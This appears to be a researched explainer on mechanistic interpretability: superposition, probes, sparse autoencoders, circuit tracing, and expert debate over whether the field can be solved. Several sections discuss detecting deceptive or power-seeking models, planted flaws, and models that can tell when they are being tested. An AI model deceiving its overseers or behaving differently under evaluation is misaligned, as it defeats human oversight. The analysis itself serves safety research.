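# Will mechanistic interpretability be solved, and would it change scientific concepts? Expert predictions and the weight of insider claims

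## What mechanistic interpretability tries to do

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by how its internal parts work. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers design the training procedure that sets the weights, but do not choose the weights themselves. The language models behind chatbots are neural networks, and their builders can describe what a model does far more easily than how it does it.

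Researchers differ on how fully they should aim to explain a network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) counts a network's decision-making as understood once people can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes a more demanding aim, which is to specify the computation completely, possibly as explicitly as in pseudocode (an informal outline of a program). Both aims go beyond older methods that compare inputs with outputs or measure which parts of an input mattered most to an answer.

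### From text to activations

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text, so that the list for "it" can pick up something from a noun ten words earlier. The other part, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately with a collection of neurons. A neuron is a computing unit that multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple function to produce one number. A common choice of function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The numbers that a part of the network produces while processing an input are its activations. After the last layer, the model converts the final list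 into a probability for every possible next token, and the process repeats with one more token added to the text.

The builders can inspect all of this. They can record the activation of every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input, according to *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a summary by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. But they do not know what the numbers represent. A weight sets how strongly one number affects another, which is of little help without knowing what either number represents. Researchers also cannot assume that a model's method resembles a human one. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. Where a person would add and carry, the network used a Fourier transform, which breaks signals into waves, and researchers recognised the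 method only in retrospect.

### Neurons, features and superposition

A network would be easier to interpret if each neuron stood for one thing. Some neurons do, such as those in image networks that respond to curves, but they seem to be rare in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to websites) and Korean text. A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is called polysemantic.

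Researchers therefore look for features instead. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in activation space. If a layer has 512 neurons, its activations define a point in a 512-dimensional space, and such a feature is a direction in that space. The further the point lies in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. A neuron that represents only one thing is the special case in which the direction lies along an axis. A circuit is a set of connected neurons or features that together carry out an identifiable step of computation.

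The word "feature" is loosely defined. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first, "any function of the input", would include arbitrary mixtures such as cat-plus-car. The second, "any property a human can understand", would exclude any properties a network might represent that people don't understand. They tentatively chose the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they acknowledged that it was slightly circular.

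Why would features fail to line up with neurons? The leading answer is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. (The researcher Nick Cammarata challenged it in 2026.) A small example shows how the overlap works. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, store three colours in two numbers by giving each colour an arrow of length 1:

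- red = (1, 0)
- green = (−1/2, √3/2)
- blue = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The arrows sit 120 degrees apart. The network stores a mixture by adding the arrows, each multiplied by the strength of its colour. To read a colour back, it takes the dot product of the stored point with that colour's arrow: multiply the matching coordinates and add. Perpendicular arrows would have a dot product of zero, and reading one colour would never pick up another. Here red and green give 1 × (−1/2) + 0 × (√3/2) = −1/2, and the other pairs give the same. That −1/2 is the interference. ReLU can remove it, but only some of the time:

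| Colours present | Stored point | Readings for red, green, blue | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| red 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| red 1, green 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| red 1, green 0.25 | (0.875, 0.22) | 0.875, −0.25, −0.625 | 0.875, 0, 0 |
| red 1, green 1, blue 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one colour present, the reading is exact. With two equal colours, the right pair comes back at half strength, and a faint green beside a strong red disappears. All three together cancel out, so white and black share the same point, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note of this geometry in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that no method of reading could separate them. The faint green, however, can be recovered by a better method of reading if at most two colours are ever present, because Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that the stored point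 then determines the colours uniquely. Someone studying single neurons would see the first neuron (the first coordinate) react to all three colours and the second react to two, although each colour has its own arrow.

The scheme helps only when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs of opposite arrows, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Larger spaces can hold many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular arrows grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. These experiments show that superposition can arise in training, but not how much of it a large language model contains, and Elhage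 and colleagues called it very unclear what would carry over. Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition either. Shi and colleagues give a simple counterexample in which two features are stored on perpendicular arrows, both turned 45 degrees from the neurons' axes, so that each neuron responds to both features even though the features don't interfere.

### The main tools

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict one chosen property from a model's activations. To build one, a researcher labels a set of sentences (as true or false, say), runs them through the model, records the activations at some layer, and fits a classifier to predict the labels. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Sharkey and colleagues stress that probes can succeed on activations that have no causal link to the output. A researcher also has to know in advance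 what to look for, and a probe's failure does not prove that the information is absent. Shi and colleagues work out a case in which two features share a single number, one pushing it up and the other down. A ReLU readout recovers both almost perfectly when the features are rare, while the best linear probe never accounts for more than half the variation in either.

Researchers test causes directly by intervening on a model's activations. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on "the capital of Italy is", saves the activations, and then runs it on "the capital of France is" while overwriting one part's activation with the saved one. If the answer shifts from Paris towards Rome, that part carries information that differs between the prompts. The test does not detect information the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. Researchers also set activations to zero,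 or add a feature's direction to the activations to see whether the output changes as they would expect from the feature's label.

Patching needs parts to patch, and if neurons are the wrong parts, researchers need some way to find better ones. The sparse autoencoder was the main proposal. It is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, an encoder turns the activations x into a strength for each dictionary feature,

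f(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ),

and a decoder rebuilds the activations by adding up the features' directions dᵢ in those strengths:

x̂ = b_d + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ.

Here Wₑ is a table of weights and the b terms are constant offsets. Training adjusts the weights, directions and offsets to make this quantity small, on average, over many recorded activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x).

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term is the sparsity penalty, which increases with feature strength and so leads the autoencoder to represent each activation with few features. The researcher sets λ. A larger value gives shorter, more legible lists of features but less accurate copies of the original activations.

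Bricken and colleagues applied this to a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion recorded activations, and examined in detail a dictionary of 4,096 features, many of them far easier to label than the neurons. But they also trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on the same layer, so they chose the size rather than discovering it in the network. The loss also doesn't depend on what the network later does with its activations, so a feature can lower the loss without being a unit that the network uses. Two leading teams have since turned away from sparse autoencoders, partly because of later results against them.

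Circuit tracing tries to identify the steps that connect features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct activations, while a transcoder learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input, also under a sparsity penalty. Replacing all the MLPs with transcoders gives a replacement model whose parts are easier to interpret. For a single prompt, the researchers then add the transcoders' errors back as unexplained "error nodes" and fix the attention patterns at their original values, which guarantees that the output matches the original model's on that prompt. Next they draw a graph whose arrows show how much each feature contributes to later ones (the strength of the source feature times the weight connecting the two), and prune it. Pruning typically removes nine in ten nodes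 and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. The pruned graph is a hypothesis, which they test by intervening on the original model.

The best-known example is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered Austin. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour Austin. The graph also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, because the researchers intervened on the original model and got the specific wrong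 answer that the graph implied.

This is evidence about only one prompt, though, which the researchers picked because the method had worked on it. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Without the error nodes, the largest replacement model for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original on half of a set of moderately hard prompts. Because the method fixes the attention patterns, it also doesn't explain why the model moved information from one place to another. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later tried to explain this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

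### What the field itself called unsolved

Sharkey and colleagues published their review in January 2025, two months before the circuit-tracing papers. More than two dozen researchers contributed, including people at Anthropic and Google DeepMind who had built some of the tools it discusses, which gives its blunt criticism some weight. They divide mechanistic interpretability into breaking a network into parts, describing what each part does, and checking the description, and they find problems at every stage.

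They report that researchers trying to break networks into parts have no satisfying formal definition of a feature, and that it is unclear whether the superposition hypothesis is true or merely useful. Sparse autoencoders lose a great deal of information. When OpenAI researchers put a dictionary of 16 million features inside GPT-4, its text prediction fell to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features also depend on the text used to find them. Dictionaries built from general web-style text tended to lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while dictionaries built from chat transcripts had one. This is a problem for a method meant to find a network's fundamental units. Another problem is that dictionaries describe a network's activations rather than its weights, where the mechanisms are. Circuit tracing partly addresses this, but only for one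 prompt at a time. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes interference between weights as a central obstacle to reading a model's circuits in general.

The problems with description and checking come from the researchers as much as from the networks. People can find a plausible meaning for almost any direction, even one chosen arbitrarily, and Sharkey and colleagues say that the field has often treated hypotheses as conclusions. Published circuits mostly cover tasks that researchers chose because they were easy to define, so they understate how hard the next one will be. The review found few tools that anyone relied on to make the most advanced systems safer.

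Researchers have used the tools above to give convincing accounts of particular steps in particular models. It is unclear whether better versions of these tools will let them understand a whole network, or by when.

Mechanistic interpretability might also contribute to science. Sharkey and colleagues hope for "microscope AI", in which researchers train a network on scientific data and then study what it has learned. A full account of a network might give scientists new concepts, or it might mostly give them concepts they already have, in an unfamiliar format.

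Outsiders cannot easily tell whom to believe, because much of the evidence comes from companies that, as the review notes, publish selectively and often have money at stake. Anyone can now run circuit tracing on models with public weights, using code that Anthropic announced in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), but Claude's weights are not public. Interested parties have already overstated the progress. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told a committee of the British House of Lords that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem, a claim that Sharkey and colleagues called false even though they had good reason to want it to be true.

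## What would count as solving it

People who disagree about whether mechanistic interpretability will be solved often have different end points in mind. The field does not even share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description", as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes. Researchers use at least four standards of success:

- a complete account, from which someone could rewrite the network by hand
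- an account good enough to predict what the network will do on new inputs
- tools that reliably detect most problems in a model
- tools that often help

These run roughly from hardest to easiest, although a complete account would not automatically deliver the rest.

### A complete account

Noa Nabeshima proposed a test for this standard in *What is the largest annual revenue a single company will get*, a question on the prediction site Manifold about income from interpretability in 2028. After the interpretability work, someone should be able to "erase and rewrite large parts of the model while maintaining performance". Nabeshima called this a high bar and did not demand it of all interpretability work. The test does not specify how large the parts must be or how far performance may drop. The new parts must work inside the trained network, which is much harder than writing a separate program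 that does the same job.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, encountered that difference in *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of tiny networks for tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. One network for that task has 432 weights, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC's researchers worked out what five of its 16 neurons compute (one, for example, tracks the largest number so far). They extended the idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, but they could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in their own version. The gap in accuracy also means that the hand-built network is right and the trained one wrong on at least 3.7% of all lists.

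ARC has an unusually exact definition of full understanding. An explanation, for ARC, is an estimate of the network's accuracy that researchers derive from its weights, without running it on examples. They then add up the explanation's surprises in bits, where one bit is a yes-or-no fact that could equally have gone the other way. They fully understand the network if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting it. For a network with ten weights that picks out the smaller of two numbers, the count goes like this:

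- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights, and for whether each of four weights is larger than 1 in size
- 4 bits for which of two coefficients is larger in each of four regions of possible inputs
- 22 bits for two near-coincidences, in which a pair of coefficients agree to about 1 part in 2,048

The total is about 40 bits, which ARC thinks plausibly matches the information training had to put in. The estimated error rate, 1 in 13,000, also agrees with the measured one. Under this accounting, researchers can't pass off a brute-force check as understanding. They could still check a deeper network region by region, but the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so the total surprise would soon exceed the number of bits in the weights.

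The largest network that ARC believes it "more-or-less" fully understands has 32 weights. ARC's Jacob Hilton has argued for an easier intermediate target, most recently in the talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (2026). The target is to estimate a network's loss (a measure of how wrong its outputs are) from its weights, at least as accurately as running it on random examples would with the same computing power. As of January 2026, ARC had not managed even this for a 432-weight network.

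Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the same aim for language models in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Ambitious interpretability aims to understand a whole network thoroughly. Gao concedes that it has no watertight definition, but thinks researchers can measure progress. For instance, they can replace a model's activations with ones simulated from written explanations and check whether the model still performs well. Every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strongest measures Gao knows of.

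One commenter replying to Gao doubted that anyone could reach full understanding, because a person can't hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Even with unlimited time to answer a single question, they would still have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturned the answer. If a good heuristic argument is enough, the commenter saw little reason to call the project ambitious.

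Manifold's *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?* is about a language model from 2019, and its criteria mix a complete account with prediction. One part of the description requires researchers to "sufficiently" understand the majority of GPT-2's computations, while another requires them to "fully" understand its operations. The market resolves only when there is a broad and sustained consensus, with no partial credit and no deadline, so it can only resolve YES or stay open forever. A commenter pointed out that the title refers to a current percentage but the rules cover something else. The market's price therefore doesn't measure how much of GPT-2 is understood, or the probability that it will be understood by a particular date.

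### Prediction, detection and usefulness

Sharkey and colleagues give the clearest statement of the prediction standard, which is that researchers should be able to predict a model's behaviour even on arbitrary inputs. To show that they had met it, researchers would write down their predictions before running the model, on inputs they had not used to build their account of it. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a written dialogue between Neel Nanda and two sceptics, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, contains a good example of such a test: use knowledge of a model's internals to write requests that look innocent but that the model will refuse. Someone who had only watched the model's behaviour would be unlikely to guess which requests those were.

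In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) test whether a written description of a neuron lets them predict how it fires and write new inputs that make it fire. This falls short of predicting what the whole model will do, and even a complete account of the model might not make that possible. One of the sceptics in the dialogue imagined researchers turning a network into a huge program with understandable variables, where every line could make sense but unforeseen interactions between the lines could still add up to deception.

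Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses the detection standard. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he describes a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie and seek power, and sets the goal of interpretability that can "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. To show success, researchers would need to know what share of the problems they had found and how often they raised false alarms. But nobody has a full list of the problems in a commercial model, so researchers plant flaws in models and ask others to find them. The sceptics in the dialogue argued that planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones if the people planting them may use only limited means, but that people allowed to use any means can defeat tools that would have caught a natural flaw. A score on planted flaws could therefore overstate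 or understate how well a tool finds natural ones.

"Reliably" also covers a wide range. Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind, suggests in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that high reliability might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophic outcome, whereas "most problems" could mean little more than half of them.

Nanda's team has adopted the last standard, tools that often help. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's move from ambitious interpretability to pragmatic interpretability, which uses whatever knowledge of internals helps with a present problem. A team meets this standard if it does better with the tool than a similar team does without it. The comparison should include easier methods, such as questioning the model or training a probe. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation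 80,000 Hours, Nanda said that a technique that helps people find a model's hidden goals faster has done something real, even if its inventors missed some nuance. Researchers have already met this standard on some tasks, so "solved" is an odd word for it.

In his introduction to the interview, the host Rob Wiblin said that tools that picked up 90% of the concepts a model was using 90% of the time "should help us muddle through", provided that people also used other techniques. His figures illustrate what partial success might look like and are not measurements. In the interview, Nanda spoke of finding deceptive AI "mediumly reliably".

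On a simple reading, such a tool would catch a given concept at a given moment with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. How good that is depends on whether the misses are random. Suppose a model draws on a deceptive plan five separate times. If the misses are random, the tool misses the plan all five times with probability 0.19⁵, or about 1 in 4,000. If the tool always misses the same tenth of concepts, and the plan is as likely as any other concept to be among them, the chance of missing it all five times is about 1 in 10.

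### What a percentage counts

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, wrote in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most neurons. Hilton, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), put researchers' understanding of the top models' inner workings below 0.01%. Both could be right, because they are measuring different things.

Researchers still have to decide what it means to understand a neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that makes the word "John" more likely both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron responds to unrelated inputs but does one thing when judged by its output. They count cases instead of neurons, and find that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts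 at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

The share of a model that needs explaining can also fall while the total rises. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. An explanation of one token would therefore cover a smaller part of the largest model but be much longer.

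Features have no fixed total. Amodei reported that Anthropic had found over 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. By that estimate, Anthropic had found at most 3% of them, but the billion is a guess. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that sparse autoencoders don't give a unique decomposition of a model's activity, and researchers choose the size of the dictionary. Counting circuits has the same problem, since no rule fixes where one circuit ends and the next begins.

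A measure called loss recovered avoids counting parts. A researcher replaces a part's output with its average and records how much worse the model gets at predicting text. The researcher then replaces the output with whatever the explanation implies it should be, and sees how much of the damage this repairs:

loss recovered = (L_average − L_explained) / (L_average − L_original).

If the loss is 3.25 for the original model, 3.50 with the average and 3.40 with the explanation, the explanation recovers 0.10 of the 0.25 increase, or 40%.

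Participants in the 2023 dialogue used this measure to sort out a disagreement about induction heads. An attention head is one of the parallel units in the attention part of a layer, and an induction head continues repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier and "A" has just appeared again, the head favours "B" next. One sceptic guessed that "they do induction" might be less than 1% of an explanation of these heads. When asked whether replacing the heads with code for strict induction would therefore recover 1% of the loss, the sceptic estimated that it would recover perhaps 10–20%.

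The result also depends on how specific the explanation is. Nanda gave the example of an attention head in GPT-2 that seems to discourage the model from copying earlier words. Restricting the head to that kind of behaviour recovered 77% of the loss, while a more specific account of how it did so recovered 30–40%.

An explanation can score highly and still leave out what matters most, because much of a model's advantage over a damaged version of itself comes from basic skills like syntax, which small models also have. Greenblatt roughly estimated that an explanation recovering less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would do no better than GPT-3.5, its predecessor. A score of 90% might therefore cover nothing that made GPT-4 worth worrying about, so he wanted about 99%. Nanda found the point compelling but thought the gap between the two models might come from a few crucial places, which researchers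 could study directly.

Counting behaviours would be closer to what users care about, but someone has to choose which behaviours to count. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that how interpretable a model looks depends on the text researchers test it on. Language models have an open-ended range of behaviours, and the dangerous ones may be those nobody thought to include.

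### When each step is 97% right

Suppose that a behaviour needs 100 steps of computation, that researchers explain each step correctly 97% of the time, and that the errors are independent. The whole explanation is then right with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, which is about 5%. Small improvements per step make a large difference:

| Each step right | All 100 steps right |
|---|---|
| 97% | 5% |
| 99% | 37% |
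| 99.9% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99% |

Good scores on single neurons or features can be misleading about the whole explanation. Suppose an explanation has 100 steps, each right on 97% of inputs. The whole explanation could be right on anywhere from 0% to 97% of inputs, depending on how the errors overlap. Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If they all fall on the same 3% of inputs, such as sarcastic ones, the whole explanation is right 97% of the time. If they are spread evenly, so that every input has exactly three wrong steps, it is never right.

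Networks also have backup routes. Nanda explains that when a model answers that Michael Jordan plays basketball, it probably looks up the fact, but it may also link the word "Jordan" to basketball and lean towards basketball because it is a common sport. Suppose each of the 100 steps had two routes, each sufficient on its own, and researchers were independently wrong about each route 3% of the time. They would be wrong about both routes of a given step only 0.09% of the time, and would predict the final answer correctly about 91% of the time. But they would be wrong about six of the 200 routes on average, so their account could predict well and still not be complete.

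Backup routes also make errors harder to find. When researchers switch off one part of a network, later parts sometimes compensate (known as self-repair), so an important step can look unimportant. The commenter who doubted Gao's aim cited self-repair as one reason they had become less optimistic.

### "Exists" and "all"

In *Reasons for my pessimism about mechanistic interpretability*, the AI safety researcher Jan Betley writes that results so far have had an "exists" quantifier, while safety might need "all". Researchers can show that a horse feature is active for a particular statement about horses, but they can't yet tell, for an arbitrary statement, whether the model treats it as being about horses. Betley compares this to knowing that one substance causes cancer without being able to tell whether an arbitrary substance does.

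Showing that a model contains no deceptive circuit is much harder than showing that it contains one. Researchers need only one convincing example to show that such a circuit exists, although even that is hard, and Betley asks how anyone would know that a "deception feature" really was one. To show that none exists, they would have to search the whole model, show that their way of dividing it up had missed nothing, and rule out deception that arises from parts that look harmless individually.

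A search that finds no deception is still evidence that a model is honest. If a tool catches 90% of deceptive models and never raises a false alarm, a pass divides the odds of deception by ten, because deceptive models pass a tenth as often as honest ones. A 10% probability of deception (odds of 1 to 9) would fall to about 1.1% (1 to 90). If the tool caught 99.9%, a pass would divide the odds by a thousand. One of the sceptics in the 2023 dialogue doubted that mechanistic interpretability would ever justify more than a tenfold update against deception, even if the research went well, but thought it could much more easily provide strong evidence *of* deception.

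People who replied to Betley said that medicine manages without "all", since doctors don't know how most drugs work and regulators approve drugs without waiting 20 years to see whether patients die. Another person agreed that guarantees looked unachievable, but for every method, not only interpretability. If that is right, people should ask less of the field. The comparison with medicine is a weaker argument, because a drug doesn't behave differently in a trial, while Nanda notes that models are already good at telling when they are being tested.

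### Which disagreements remain

Some apparent disagreements come from different standards of understanding. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), by Gao and others at OpenAI, reports circuits that the researchers can "fully understand", and two months later ARC reported failing to understand a network with 432 weights. The OpenAI researchers had made their models easier to read by training them to have mostly zero weights. They looked for circuits that were enough to perform particular simple tasks, whereas ARC wanted to account for a whole network's accuracy. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes "a long path" from this work to the complex behaviours of OpenAI's most powerful models.

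Amodei and Nanda also disagree less than the titles of their posts suggest. Nanda wrote his to rebut the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI, but later added a note that Amodei had not explicitly claimed this. Nanda's main concern is deception by a system much cleverer than its makers, which a tool could miss even if it detected most of a model's problems. They still differ on reliability, since Amodei expects a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, while Nanda expects that the tools won't become highly reliable without a breakthrough, possibly one made by AI researchers.

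The disagreement about loss recovered also remains, because Nanda and the sceptics were using the same measure. If an explanation recovers half the loss, the missing half might come from another algorithm that nobody has noticed. Nanda suggested that the test itself might cause some of the gap, because replacing one part of the network gives the rest inputs it never received in training. Researchers could retrain the rest of the network around the explanation and see whether performance recovers. If it did, they would have to check that the network had not relearned what the explanation left out somewhere else.

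## The argument that thorough understanding is achievable, premise by premise

Amodei, Gao and Goodfire have all argued that researchers can come to understand neural networks far more thoroughly than they do now. Their reasons amount to four claims:

- Researchers can read and change every number inside a network.
- A network's computation has structure that people can grasp.
- Researchers can work out this structure fast enough to keep up with new models.
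- AI systems can do most of the work.

Amodei, Goodfire and Gao aren't equally confident. In April 2025 Amodei felt that the field was "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way". Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* calls the challenge solvable but adds that success is not guaranteed. Gao concedes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that full understanding "might not even be possible", but defends the research as a bet that would bring very large benefits if it succeeded. Gao could therefore be right to try even if some of the four claims turn out to be false.

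### Access to every number

Biologists work with partial and noisy measurements, but anyone who has a model's weights can measure everything in it and repeat an experiment exactly with a single number changed. Goodfire concludes that networks should be easier to understand than living things, which scientists have already learned a great deal about. Amodei makes a similar point when he invites neuroscientists into interpretability.

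Critics can accept all of this and still doubt that access leads to understanding. Two cases from neuroscience help test that doubt: a worm whose wiring biologists have mapped, and a computer chip that two researchers studied as if it were a brain.

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and in 1986 biologists published a wiring diagram that had taken them 15 years to trace. Simulations still reproduce only a few of its behaviours, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues). OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, can simulate basic crawling, but not learning or the way the worm steers by temperature. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm simulates 136 of the neurons and reproduces the worm's zigzag path towards a chemical.

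The worm's wiring diagram leaves out much of what a simulation needs. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, used light to activate the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons in 113 worms. When they simulated the same experiment from the wiring diagram, the simulation predicted the strengths of the responses less accurately than giving every pair the average response would have (R² below 0). Agreement was still poor after they adjusted the strength and sign of every connection to fit the measurements.

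One reason is that the worm's neurons also release chemicals that drift to other neurons without passing through any mapped connection. Worms with a mutation that disrupts this signalling matched the wiring diagram somewhat better.

This is only weak evidence against the optimists, because artificial networks don't have these gaps. The weights give the strength and sign of every connection, and signals travel only through the connections in the code. Zanichelli and colleagues describe brain models as severely short of data. One group trained networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict neural activity about 20 time steps ahead. By extrapolation, predicting 180 steps would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Bricken and colleagues, by comparison, had 8 billion recorded activations for a single layer of a small language model.

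The chip is a better test, because the researchers had complete access to it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. Another team had reconstructed all 3,510 of its transistors, accurately enough for a simulated copy to run video games. Jonas and Kording treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the chip's behaviours and applied standard neuroscience methods.

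"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" first describes the effects of removing transistors one at a time from a simulated chip, much as neuroscientists study brain damage. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and some transistors were necessary for only one game. Even the transistors needed only for Donkey Kong do simple, general jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, so it would be wrong to call them Donkey Kong transistors. A different set of games would have given a different list.

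Jonas and Kording also looked for transistors whose activity tracked something on the screen. A few closely tracked the brightness of the most recent pixel, but the ones they examined had no direct role in setting it. With a third method, they searched for patterns shared across all the transistors and found the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Those findings were correct but did little to explain how the chip works. None of the methods produced the explanation engineering students learn, in which transistors make up logic gates, gates make up adders, and adders and memory registers carry out instructions.

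This is a serious warning for interpretability researchers, who use closely related methods when they silence neurons to see what breaks and label features by what activates them. But Jonas and Kording describe their own use of the methods as naive. They simulated only the startup of each game, and none of their experiments isolated a single operation. They thought that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating one piece of arithmetic. Interpretability researchers can arrange this kind of experiment, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they swapped Texas for California and left the rest of the question unchanged.

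The chip also differs from a trained network in a way that weakens the optimists' case. An intelligible account of the chip was certain to exist because people designed it, whereas nobody designed the internals of a language model. Researchers have complete access to those internals, but access only helps if there is something in them that people can understand.

### Structure that people can grasp

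Optimists point to the structure researchers have already found. Amodei describes a neuron in an early image network that detected cars by checking for wheels underneath. Goodfire cites language models that arrange numbers along a helix and add them by rotation, and takes such cases as a sign that networks settle on concise representations. These discoveries are real, but researchers naturally report the structure they find, so the examples can't show how much of a network has such structure.

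In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Laura Hiscott argue that most of what a leading model does can't be reduced to an explanation a person could keep in mind. The model's weights fill terabytes. Such an explanation might be a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, about a billion times smaller than the weights. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, engineers could probably replace the model with something far smaller. They quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could pick out a pedestrian in an image, people would have solved the problem long ago.

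This is a good argument against a one-paragraph explanation, but few people expect one. An explanation could fill a library that researchers consult one page at a time. A long explanation can also be easy to understand. A telephone directory is very hard to compress, yet anyone can understand how it works. If much of a model consists of stored facts, the explanation would be long mainly because the list of facts is long, and only the rules for using the list would need to be short.

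Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that a summary leaves out exceptions, and that a model's rare, odd cases are often the dangerous ones. This point is harder to answer than their first. Nanda raises a similar worry in his May 2025 essay, where he describes models as having some clean structure along with a "long tail" of special cases, crude rules of thumb and half-learned behaviour. He guesses that important abilities, including deception, belong to the clean part, but he isn't sure.

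Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the field's record, which they see as a series of exciting methods that disappointed. One example is saliency maps, which are supposed to highlight the parts of an input that mattered most. The maps barely changed when researchers scrambled layers of the network. This seriously undermines saliency maps, but they were never an attempt to find a network's mechanisms. A more relevant example concerns BERT, an older language model. Researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron, but the pattern vanished when they tried a different collection of text.

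They propose instead to study patterns of activity across many neurons at once, much as meteorologists predict the weather without following individual molecules. They note that models often behave much the same after researchers delete entire layers, which suggests that the overall organisation matters more than any one part. That would be a reason to look for larger units, but it doesn't show that those units will be impossible to understand.

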